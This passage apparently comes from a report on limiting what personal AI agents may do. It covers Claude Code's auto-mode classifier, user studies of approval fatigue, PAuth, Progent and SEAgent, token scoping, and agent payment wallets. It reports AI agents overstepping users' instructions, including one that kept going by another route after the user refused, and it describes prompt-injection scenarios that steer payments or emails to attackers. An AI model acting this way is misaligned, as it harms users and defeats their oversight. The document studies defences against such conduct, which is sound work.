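4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

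The classifier applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or skipping a required review. It also decides whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore cannot argue for a bad action, and a stranger's text in a web page never reaches the classifier directly. But withholding this information also prevents the classifier from determining where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

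### How often auto mode is wrong

On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the last group is so small, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, sometimes because of an earlier approval for something similar. Muse's "allow always" button similarly applied one approval to later messages.

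Auto mode did far worse on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks, such as cleaning up "stale" jobs, where the user's aim was clear but the exact targets often were not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The test also predates the changes Anthropic announced in August. Still, people often give personal agents vague instructions such as "tidy up my inbox", which also leave the exact targets unclear.

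Anthropic justifies auto mode by comparing it with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

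The decline within sessions is the clearest measurement yet of approval fatigue in people supervising an agent. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but these reasons don't easily explain such a large gap.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and a model graded the harm.

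Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps, whose users include people who do not program. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

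### A study of data permissions

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, accepted at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) reports a study of 205 people in the United States, recruited from an online research panel. Participants helped to train an imaginary personal assistant. In each of 20 questions, the assistant asked permission to share particular data with a tool to complete a task, and participants could allow or refuse this once or always. The tasks came from eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance. Five of the questions included data that the task did not need.

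Granting too much was more common than granting too little. About 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once, and 91% withheld something necessary at least once. Nobody got every decision right, and only 18.7% were right for at least 90% of the data types. Participants were cautious with obviously sensitive items, withholding a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport details 54.0%. They were much less careful with data whose purpose was unclear, such as the name of an online workspace, for which 88.9% of decisions granted access that the task did not require.

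Participants chose "always share" for 48.9% of health and fitness data but only 22.2% of financial data. The health tasks included diet and exercise, which may partly explain the difference. Designers still should not make permanent sharing the default for health records just because many people would choose it, since a disclosure can't be undone.

Seeing the assistant err made people more cautious. When it requested only necessary data, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% when it also requested unnecessary data. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%.

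This caution depended on spotting the error. Participants refused to share an unnecessary item 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary, but shared it 78.2% of the time when they mistook it for something the task needed. Explaining in the request what each item is for can help users tell the difference.

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict each person's answers. They combined a language model, which was given the person's earlier decisions, with a method common in shopping recommendations that draws on people who made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of the "always" and "never" answers correctly. A program that shared everything would have scored about 69%, the proportion of those answers that were "always". The predictor scored 66.9% without any of a person's earlier decisions and 77.7% with decisions from one to four tasks.

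When the predictor answered only the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 26% of requests. For payment details, where mistakes are expensive, it was right only 59.1% of the time, mostly because it withheld details that people would have shared. Across all data, it would have released 15.2% of what people wanted to keep private.

A more accurate predictor would still often share too much, because it learns from people's choices and people often share too much. Prediction seems most useful for low-risk data on which people mostly agree, such as music preferences, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a bank statement.

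A simulated assistant lets researchers ask many people the same question and know in advance which data the task needs. It can show that people misjudge what is necessary and that these errors change their answers. But participants had no real passport number or money at stake, and the study took about 18 minutes, so it cannot show how people answer after six months of daily use. Wu and colleagues also warned participants about unnecessary requests and asked about their privacy concerns first, which probably made the participants more careful than usual. The study covered access to data and did not test whether people would catch a mistaken payment or email.

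### When fewer requests prevent more harm

If the user reviews everything, the number of harmful actions that take effect is

harmful actions proposed × share that the reviewer misses.

The share missed may rise with the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes attention as a finite pool, so that a system sending 500 requests a day may be less safe than one sending five. But once software chooses which actions to show, some harmful ones will run without the user seeing them. The total becomes

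harmful actions not shown + (harmful actions shown × share missed).

In this illustrative example, with invented numbers, an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a month and 20 of them are harmful:

| | Ask about all 1,000 | Ask about the 50 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that run without a request | 0 | 4 |
| Harmful actions shown to the user | 20 | 16 |
| Share of these that she misses | 90% | 50% |
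| Harmful actions that take effect | 18 | 12 |

Asking less often prevents six more harmful actions, even though the software overlooks four. If the user missed only half of the harmful actions she was asked about, no matter how many requests she received, asking every time would be better, because 10 harmful actions would take effect instead of 12.

The benefit of showing fewer requests depends on how attentive people are when they see few. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% after many requests. At those rates, the totals in the example would be about 17 and 19, so cutting the number of requests would help only slightly.

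A preregistered experiment found a case in which fewer permission requests went with more harm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

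The group with rules received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. People asked to review every action blocked 59.6%, and those with the model's help blocked 53.9%. Only the difference between the group with rules and the group that reviewed every action remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When they were then asked about unwanted actions, they approved 66.8% of them, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action. Yan can't tell why. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the rules also affected which actions people saw. All three groups reported feeling in control, so how confident users feel doesn't indicate how well a design protects them.

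"Never" would have been a better rule for private data, since none of the day's tasks required any, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would require them to decide on. The software could also propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. People can also approve requests repeatedly out of habit, so the user should confirm each proposed rule before it takes effect.

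### What a useful request contains

The wording and layout of a request also affect how many dangers people miss. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four request designs on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records.

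| What the request shows | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

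Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last step, arranging those facts around the consequence, may have helped further, but with 20 people per design the data are also compatible with no effect. Half of the proposed actions were harmful, so participants had more reason to stay alert than Ana would with an agent that is usually right.

Suppose Ana has asked her agent to pay the rent, and it has taken the account number from the forged email about Daniel's new bank. A good request would include these parts:

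| Part | What Ana sees | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction, word for word | "Pay Daniel this month's rent" | The agent has gone beyond the task |
| The exact details | $1,400 to the account ending 2907 | The wrong amount or payee |
| The source of each value | Amount from your lease; account number from an email sent by an address Daniel has never used | A stranger supplied the value |
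| The consequence | First payment to this account; you may not get the money back | A routine-looking action could be costly |

For health data, the exact details would be the record's name, the pages and the recipient. The software must take all of this from the tool call and its own log, not from the agent's description. Showing the source requires tracking like CaMeL's, and when the tracking has a gap, the request should show the source as unknown. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, so a clear summary of the consequence can still falsely reassure someone. They recommend linking each statement to its evidence.

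Ana's approval should cover only the payment she saw, which the gate can enforce with the signed digest used for deletions. If she refuses to let the agent email a document, the gate should also stop it from sharing the document through a link. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach.

### Asking rarely or asking every time

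Asking every time does not depend on software to recognise which actions are risky, and in Yan's short session it blocked the most unwanted actions. People also disagree about risk. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately, so any automatic selection will leave out something a particular user would have wanted to see. Frequent requests therefore make sense for the first few days with a new agent or newly connected app.

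The advantage is unlikely to last if the requests keep coming, judging by Claude Code's users, who approve nearly everything or turn the checks off. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), one participant who imagined checking every step said "I'd rather do it myself". The same paper found that people were content with fewer checks when the agent was accurate. It weighs the time spent checking against the time needed to find and redo mistakes. That trade-off suits work that can be redone, but redoing a payment doesn't recover money sent to a thief.

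Agents that handle email, payments and health data should ask rarely, but always before a serious irreversible action. If reversible actions run without a request, Ana should get only a few requests a day, in terms she understands. She is more likely to judge a payment to her landlord correctly than Anthropic's testers were to judge one command among dozens. But participants in Hossain and colleagues' study still approved about a quarter of harmful actions with the best design, so limits on amounts and recipients must apply even after she approves a payment.

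The software can also watch for signs that a user has stopped reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, and whether people stop looking for more information when the stakes rise. If Ana starts approving payments within a second, more warnings would probably make things worse. The gate could hold new payments until she has time to look at them, or lower the daily limit on money leaving her account.

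## PAuth and Progent: permissions that cover one task and then expire

A gate can limit Ana's approval to one email to Daniel, but the token used to send it would also work for a message to anyone else. Two research systems, PAuth and Progent, are designed to make the permission itself as narrow as the task. PAuth checks each action at the service that holds the account, while Progent checks it in software between the agent and its tools.

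### What an OAuth scope leaves out

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the difference between an operator and an operation. An operator is a tool, such as "transfer". An operation is the tool with its details filled in, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. OAuth scopes cover operators, so to let an agent pay Bob $100, the user has to permit transfers in general, and the bank never learns the amount or recipient she intended.

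Gmail has the same gap. None of the scopes Google lists for it restricts mail to a particular recipient or text. A few scopes do limit when add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, can act. One lets an add-on manage drafts and send mail only when the user interacts with it. That wouldn't suit an agent that answers mail while Ana is asleep, and it still doesn't restrict who receives the mail.

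Adding more scopes would not solve the problem. A bank that offered ten spending limits for each of 200 payees would need 2,000 scopes, and more to restrict dates or the number of payments. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some values don't exist when the user gives permission. If she asks the agent to pay a quarter of her card balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance.

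### How PAuth turns a request into permitted calls

Suppose Ana asks her agent to check her Citi card balance and, if it exceeds $1,000, pay off a quarter of it from her Chase account. Sharma and colleagues use nearly the same example.

1. Ana digitally signs the text of her request, so the agent can't alter it. Citi and Chase each receive a copy.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program. The model sees only the request and a description of the available tools, so a stranger's email can't influence it.
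3. Ordinary software checks that the program uses only a small, permitted part of Python. If it doesn't, the model gets two more attempts. If those fail too, the bank permits no calls for this task without asking Ana.
4. The software extracts the part of the program that leads to each call the bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this a natural-language slice. Chase's slice is a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
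5. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and the call that produced it.
6. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 to Citi and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300 and makes the transfer.

If a hidden instruction leads the agent to request $301, or to send the $300 to somebody else, the call doesn't match the slice. Chase then asks Ana about that exact payment.

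The check is deterministic because the language model's part in it ends before the agent makes any calls. Ordinary code then checks each call, so the same call with the same envelopes always gets the same result, whatever the agent has read in the meantime.

The translation can still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues expect most errors to cause an unnecessary question, since a faulty rule would permit an attacker's payment only if it happened to contain the attacker's account and amount. This argument is persuasive for payees but less so for conditions. If the model left out the $1,000 condition, that omission alone would cause Chase to allow a payment Ana didn't want.

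CaMeL also derives a program from the user's request and tracks where values come from, but it does both in the agent's own software. PAuth's check runs at the bank, so it works even if malware has taken over the agent.

### PAuth's results and assumptions

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark. They also made 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for example by changing a payee, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. PAuth referred all 634 to the user, which they count as blocking, so the protection depends on how the user answers.

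All 100 tasks ran without a question after the researchers filled in the missing details, but only 71 did with the original wording. One original request asked the agent to check and update next month's rent payment, while the new version identified the scheduled payment and gave the amount, $1,200. The 71% is a better guide to ordinary use, though it may still be too high because people often give vaguer instructions than those in a benchmark.

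When a request is clear, PAuth can spare the user many approvals. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, but one signed request covered all the calls in a task. Translating the request cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, but every service involved has to pay for its own translation.

When a request lacks a detail, the agent can look it up and give the user a revised request to sign, with the new detail highlighted. But if the agent takes a false address for Bob from tampered meeting notes and Ana signs the revised request, every service will treat that address as her choice.

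PAuth also requires each service to read the user's request, because the service needs it to check the agent's calls. If Ana asks her agent to move a therapy appointment and pay the clinic, her bank learns about the appointment. The prototype sends each request to every connected service, even those with no part in the task. A consumer version should send it only to the services that need it.

Sharma and colleagues intend PAuth to leave no permissions in place after a task ends, but they leave it to each service to stop an agent from replaying an authorised call in another session. A bank, for example, would have to record which payments it had already made for a task so that it could refuse repeats, much as the gated delete function accepts each approval only once.

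### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

Progent needs no cooperation from the bank or mail provider. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a policy check between the agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For a task involving Ana's letting agency, it might look like this in simplified form:

```
allow   search_email  when sender == "office@lettings.example"
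allow   send_email    when to == "office@lettings.example"
forbid  send_email    when attachment matches "passport"
```

"Forbid" rules take priority over rules that allow a call, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it then returns the reason to the agent and lets it try another approach, but a rule can instead stop the agent or refer the call to the user.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside text. The user, the developer or an employer can add permanent rules, and the model's policy can't permit anything those rules forbid.

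Progent can handle a request such as "Do whatever the letting agency asks in its email", which CaMeL's planner can't turn into steps in advance. At first, the policy allows the agent only to find the email. If the agency asks for Ana's latest payslip, the model drafts a new policy that also allows the agent to open the payslip and email the agency.

Before the new policy takes effect, Progent compares it with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

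A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

so that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Ana's new policy adds calls, so it needs approval. If a hidden instruction later persuades the model to add a stranger as a recipient, that change needs approval too. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement: without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

The comparison doesn't account for where a value came from. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the user approves a policy that allows Slack messages to anyone, and the model narrows it to one recipient after the agent has looked up the name. If a forged source supplied the name, the narrower policy would allow messages to the wrong person and still take effect automatically. An approval request that names the recipient from the start is safer.

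On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies, the results depended on how the test treated policy changes:

| Treatment of policy changes | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| All changes approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every addition | 0% |

The agent remained about as useful as before. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent with automatic approval reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%.

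Shi and colleagues chose automatic approval to represent a careless user. With that choice, the 1.0% mainly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies, because the solver's comparison prevents harm only when someone refuses an addition. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that AgentDojo's attacks are weak, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. Only 6% of policy changes added permissions, which is more encouraging for users because a person could plausibly read that many requests.

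*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make errors when they write policies by hand, the system doesn't cover harmful text in the agent's answers, and a malicious tool result might cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the last objection as long as somebody reviews the additions. Shi and colleagues accept that Progent can't prevent false text or attacks that use only permitted actions, such as a listing that tricks the agent into choosing the attacker's product.

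### Fixed rules for every task

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that uses fixed rules instead. It applies mandatory access control, an older method from operating systems in which programs must follow central rules they can't change. Developers label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. SEAgent records which tools and agents pass information to one another during a request, and checks each path against its rules. One rule blocks a sensitive write action if the agent has read untrusted outside content. Another blocks email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.

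No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on the AgentDojo or InjecAgent benchmarks. In a separate test on harmless tasks, it raised only two false alarms, both when the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms but also the protection, since anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages.

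The rules are easy to audit, but they don't depend on what the user asked for. If a designer labels sending email as moderately sensitive, the rule on outside content would stop Ana's agent from answering Daniel, because the agent has to read his email first.

| | PAuth | Progent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | At each service | Between the agent and its tools | Within the agent system |
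| Who writes the rules | Each service's model, from the request | A model, from the request and later results | Developers, in advance |
| What the rules restrict | Exact details of each call | Tools and their details | Paths between labelled tools |
| A call that no rule covers | Ask the user | Block | Allow |

Sharma and colleagues argue that fixed rules and permission for a particular task serve different purposes. A rule that caps payments at $500 does not entitle an agent to spend $499 when the user told it to pay $100. A personal agent can use fixed rules as the outer limit and narrower rules for each task. Progent's permanent rules already allow this combination.

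### When a misled agent has a narrow permission

Most tests of these systems report how many attacks succeed, but an attack succeeds only if the model chooses a harmful action and the service carries it out. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates these two events. In its test, a model reads content with a hidden instruction and chooses its next action. The software then submits that exact action to the same service under different permissions, resetting the service each time. Any difference in the outcome therefore comes from the permissions, not from a change in the model's choice.

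He wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, and ran them on five small models. The models chose an action outside the task in 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions. With a broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of those actions, and the others failed for unrelated reasons. With a token limited to the task's actions and resources, the service carried out none of them and refused no permitted requests.

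As Hagverdiyev says, a correctly enforced limit should result in zero successful attacks. The useful finding is that the narrow token prevented the harm even though the model was still just as misled. Someone who measured only successful attacks might wrongly conclude that the model had become better at resisting them.

Hagverdiyev supplied the right permission in the test, so it doesn't show that software can work one out. Hagverdiyev also didn't check whether the agents finished their tasks. After a refusal, the proportion that continued safely ranged from about 54% for one model to 100% for another. In an earlier pilot, an agent with a narrow permission made the same legitimate payment twice. Ana's agent could pay her rent twice unless the permission also limited the number of payments.

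### What expiry limits

A narrow scope limits what someone can do with a token, and expiry limits how long they can do it. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Google's access tokens usually last an hour. The table compares a 60-minute token with a 5-minute one, assuming that theft is equally likely at any point in the token's life and that the service accepts the token until it expires.

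| Event | 60-minute token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies only the access token | Access for up to 60 minutes, 30 on average | Access for up to 5 minutes, 2.5 on average |
| A thief can also use the refresh token | Access until someone revokes it | The same |
| Ana forgets an app that has a refresh token | Access continues | The same |
| Ana forgets an app without a refresh token | Access ends within 60 minutes | Access ends within 5 minutes |
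| A misled agent sends an email | The email goes out | The same |
| Renewals needed in 24 hours | 24 | 288 |

A thief's program can still copy a lot of mail in five minutes, but a stolen token no longer works an hour later. Ana doesn't have to approve the extra renewals, though they add traffic, and the agent stops sooner if the server issuing the tokens fails.

For a single task, the service should issue either no refresh token or one that expires with the task. If Ana asks her agent to wait for Daniel's answer and then confirm a viewing, the agent might need to renew its access for three days, but it doesn't need to do so next month.

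Users can also revoke access before it expires. *Google Email Connection*, a help page from the software company Kolleno, describes the two usual ways to do this, which are revoking access in the Google account and disconnecting Gmail in the app's settings. Revoking at Google is safer if the user no longer trusts the company, because disconnecting in the app relies on the company to discard its tokens. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting the current access token after revocation, so a shorter lifetime also makes revocation take effect sooner. Since people forget to revoke access, the software should automatically revoke a task's permission when the task ends.

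Another protection against theft is to bind a token to one holder. With DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), defined in the internet standard RFC 9449, the program holds a private key and uses it to sign a new proof for every request. According to Hagverdiyev, the proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the access token. A thief who copies the token but not the key can't produce a valid proof, and the service can reject a reused one. In Hagverdiyev's checks, his implementation rejected both attempts.

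DPoP helps most if the key is stored where a thief can't reach it, such as on separate hardware. It doesn't determine which actions are acceptable. The proof covers the web address that receives the request but not the body, which would normally contain an email's recipient and text.

None of these measures stops an agent that someone misleads while its token is valid. The agent is the rightful holder, so it has both the key and the token, and it can send Ana's mail to a stranger before the token expires. The broad token in Hagverdiyev's test had a valid signature and an expiry date, yet the service carried out 1,649 harmful actions with it. Adding DPoP to the narrow token prevented no further harm, because the narrow scope had already stopped all of those actions.

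### Standards for narrower permissions

Token exchange (RFC 8693) already provides some of what narrower permissions require. It lets a program trade one token for another, and the issuing server can give the new token fewer scopes or restrict it to one service. A company could keep Ana's broad token in a protected store and give the agent a read-only token for each morning's summary. But the new token is only as precise as the scopes the service offers, so exchanging a token at Gmail could not produce one that lets the agent send mail only to Daniel.

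Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) fill in some of those details. A program can request permission to make one $1,400 payment to Daniel's usual account, and the bank can show Ana those terms and later enforce them. Some payment credentials similarly cover only one purchase. Sharma and colleagues object that every value must be known when the user gives permission, so the standard can't express an amount such as a quarter of a balance that nobody has looked up yet. They also say that a task with several steps requires a series of approvals. The extra approvals matter less for personal payments, where a gate should require approval for each new payee anyway.

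Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The July revision of MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A service that follows its rules must accept only tokens issued specifically for that service and must not pass other tokens along. This prevents a calendar service from using Ana's calendar token to open her mailbox.

Under the MCP specification, programs should request only the scopes they need, but those scopes can accumulate. When an agent lacks a scope, the service refuses the call and names the missing one. The agent's software should then request a new token that covers this scope and all the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions needed for other work. If Ana's agent starts with read access and then needs to send one email, its next token will probably allow both reading and sending. Progent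 can drop a permission after a step, whereas MCP's standard procedure only adds them.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, says the guidance on added scopes and refresh tokens exists because agents run long tasks that may need new privileges midway. That need is reasonable, but the software should return to the smallest set of scopes when a task ends. MCP allows this because it doesn't require the server that issues tokens to provide refresh tokens.

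The main practical objection to PAuth and the narrower standards is that services have to adopt them first. An agent company can't make Gmail enforce a limit on recipients that Google doesn't offer, and a bank has little reason to run a language model on every customer's request until many customers use agents. Sharma and colleagues suggest that especially sensitive services adopt PAuth directly. For the rest, a trusted proxy could hold the ordinary OAuth token, check each call against the task and forward only the calls that match it.

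Such a proxy would work with today's Gmail. Progent can run in much the same position, though its proxy version can't check the agent's built-in tools that bypass it. Either would stop a misled agent from writing to a stranger. But the proxy must still hold a token that can send mail to anyone, so an attacker who breaks into it could do the same. Until services enforce narrower permissions themselves, the company should protect the proxy as carefully as the mailbox.

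## ChatGPT Wallet, Link and the banks: limits on what an agent can pay

Card networks can issue a substitute card number for a single purchase, whereas Gmail has no token that works for only one email. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and launched on 13 November 2026, relies on these substitute numbers. Several banks, however, refuse to let agents that log in to customers' accounts move any money.

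### A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

The wallet works inside dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Suppose Ana asks her dot to buy a desk lamp.

1. Ana has already added her card. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* says she does this once, in a secure form, and never types the number into the chat.
2. The dot finds a lamp, puts it in the shop's basket and prepares the checkout.
3. Ana sees the merchant, the lamp, the total and the card. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*, she can also review any available shipping or recurring-payment terms, which would help her notice an unwanted subscription.
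4. She approves with a face or fingerprint check, which creates a record of what she authorised.
5. The card network issues a payment token. This has nothing to do with an OAuth access token. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes it as a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The shop charges the token, and the cost appears on Ana's real card.

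Ana's approval doesn't guarantee that she gets the lamp. The card issuer can decline the charge, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* warns that an approved payment may not mean the shop has accepted the order. So the dot should check for the shop's confirmation before it tries again.

Help Net Security reports that fraud systems designed to stop automated checkouts may reject legitimate purchases by agents. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) lists Delta, United Airlines and Amazon among the companies that ban such purchases.

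The security check stops a misled model from approving its own purchase, but Ana may still approve one without reading the screen. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product category and time. Business Today describes spending limits as already available, but Asianet Newsable and Hindustan Times report that the first release leaves them out. Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, expects users to want fewer checks. In The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, he imagines an agent offering to stop asking after its user has approved a thousand purchases.

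### What the card number itself limits

Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Meta says Link generates a one-time-use card, so the real card details stay hidden. Link also covers lost or damaged items and some returns.

A payment credential can limit the amount, the merchant, the time and the number of uses. Link's card limits the number of uses, and Meta mentions no other restriction. ChatGPT Wallet's token has an expiry date, and only Business Today's launch report calls it single-use. Ana approves a particular merchant and total, but neither Help Net Security nor The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* mentions that the token would be declined at another merchant or for a larger amount.

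That lock matters because a one-time card may be misused the first time it is used. Suppose Ana approves $60 for the lamp, and instructions on a malicious page then lead the agent to enter the card number on a different website. The table compares two kinds of card, ignoring any other checks by the issuer.

| After Ana approves $60 to the lamp shop | Card limited to one use | Card limited to one use, this shop and $60 |
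|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the number on another site | The payment goes through | Refused |
| The shop charges $600 | The payment goes through | Refused |
| The shop charges $60 again next month | Refused | Refused |
| A thief copies the number after the purchase | Useless to the thief | Useless to the thief |
| The lamp is a counterfeit | The payment goes through | The payment goes through |

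Instant Checkout, an earlier ChatGPT shopping feature, used a narrower credential, a Shared Payment Token that Stripe issued for one merchant and one cart total. According to Quartz (2026), few merchants adopted the feature, partly because OpenAI charged 4% on each sale, and OpenAI discontinued it in March 2026. Shops also had to connect their systems to it. The new wallet's token looks like any other card number, so it works in an ordinary checkout and can be used at more shops. The network or issuer could still enforce the merchant and total Ana approved, without any change to the shop's checkout.

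### Signed mandates, for when the user is absent

Ana can't approve an exact total for something that isn't on sale yet. If she wants her agent to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, even if she is asleep, she has to set the terms beforehand.

Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) partly for this situation. Finextra's *OpenAI and Stripe team on ChatGPT payments* reported in September 2025 that more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, had backed it. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what someone has agreed to. The signature lets others check who agreed and whether anyone has changed the terms since.

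In the version of AP2 that Google published in 2025, the shop and the user both sign the cart when the user is present. The shop's signature commits it to selling those items at that price. Ana's device then shows her the cart and adds her signature, using a key that the agent doesn't control. If the agent or the shop changes the price afterwards, the signatures no longer match the cart.

When she is absent, her signature comes first:

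1. Ana signs an intent mandate. It might allow two tickets to a named concert, from either of two sellers, for at most $200 in total, until Friday.
2. The agent finds two tickets for $180 and shows the seller her mandate.
3. The seller signs a cart that lists the exact tickets and the price.
4. Software compares the cart with the mandate. If the cart has price p, seller s and time t, the purchase can go ahead only if p ≤ $200, s is one of the two sellers, and t is no later than Friday.
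5. If the seller can't tell whether the tickets are what Ana wants, it can insist that she confirm the purchase.

A separate payment mandate shows the card network and issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present. They can then treat the payment differently from one Ana made herself.

An AP2 intent mandate can include a description in ordinary language, such as "good seats". Ordinary code can check a price, a seller or a date, but a person or a model has to interpret the description. PAuth has the same difficulty with vague requests. With AP2, a careful designer would put every condition that protects money into a field that code can check, and use the description only to choose among tickets that meet those conditions.

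The signing screen, like any approval request, should show the terms from the mandate rather than the agent's description. Another risk is that a seller who can read Ana's $200 limit might charge her the full amount.

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and announced in March 2026, records similar information. It links the user's identity and instructions to the resulting purchase, and can show each party only the information that party needs. This could hide Ana's spending limit from the seller while letting the card network enforce it.

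Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, helps a shop tell a recognised agent from other automated visitors. The agent signs its requests, and the shop checks the signature against a list of known agents. The signature is tied to the shop's address, so a thief can't reuse it at another shop, and it expires quickly. Shops that work with ChatGPT Wallet are asked to recognise agents with a related method, Web Bot Auth. Neither method shows whether Ana wanted the lamp. A recognised agent can still sign its requests correctly after someone has misled it, so the shop also needs evidence of her approval.

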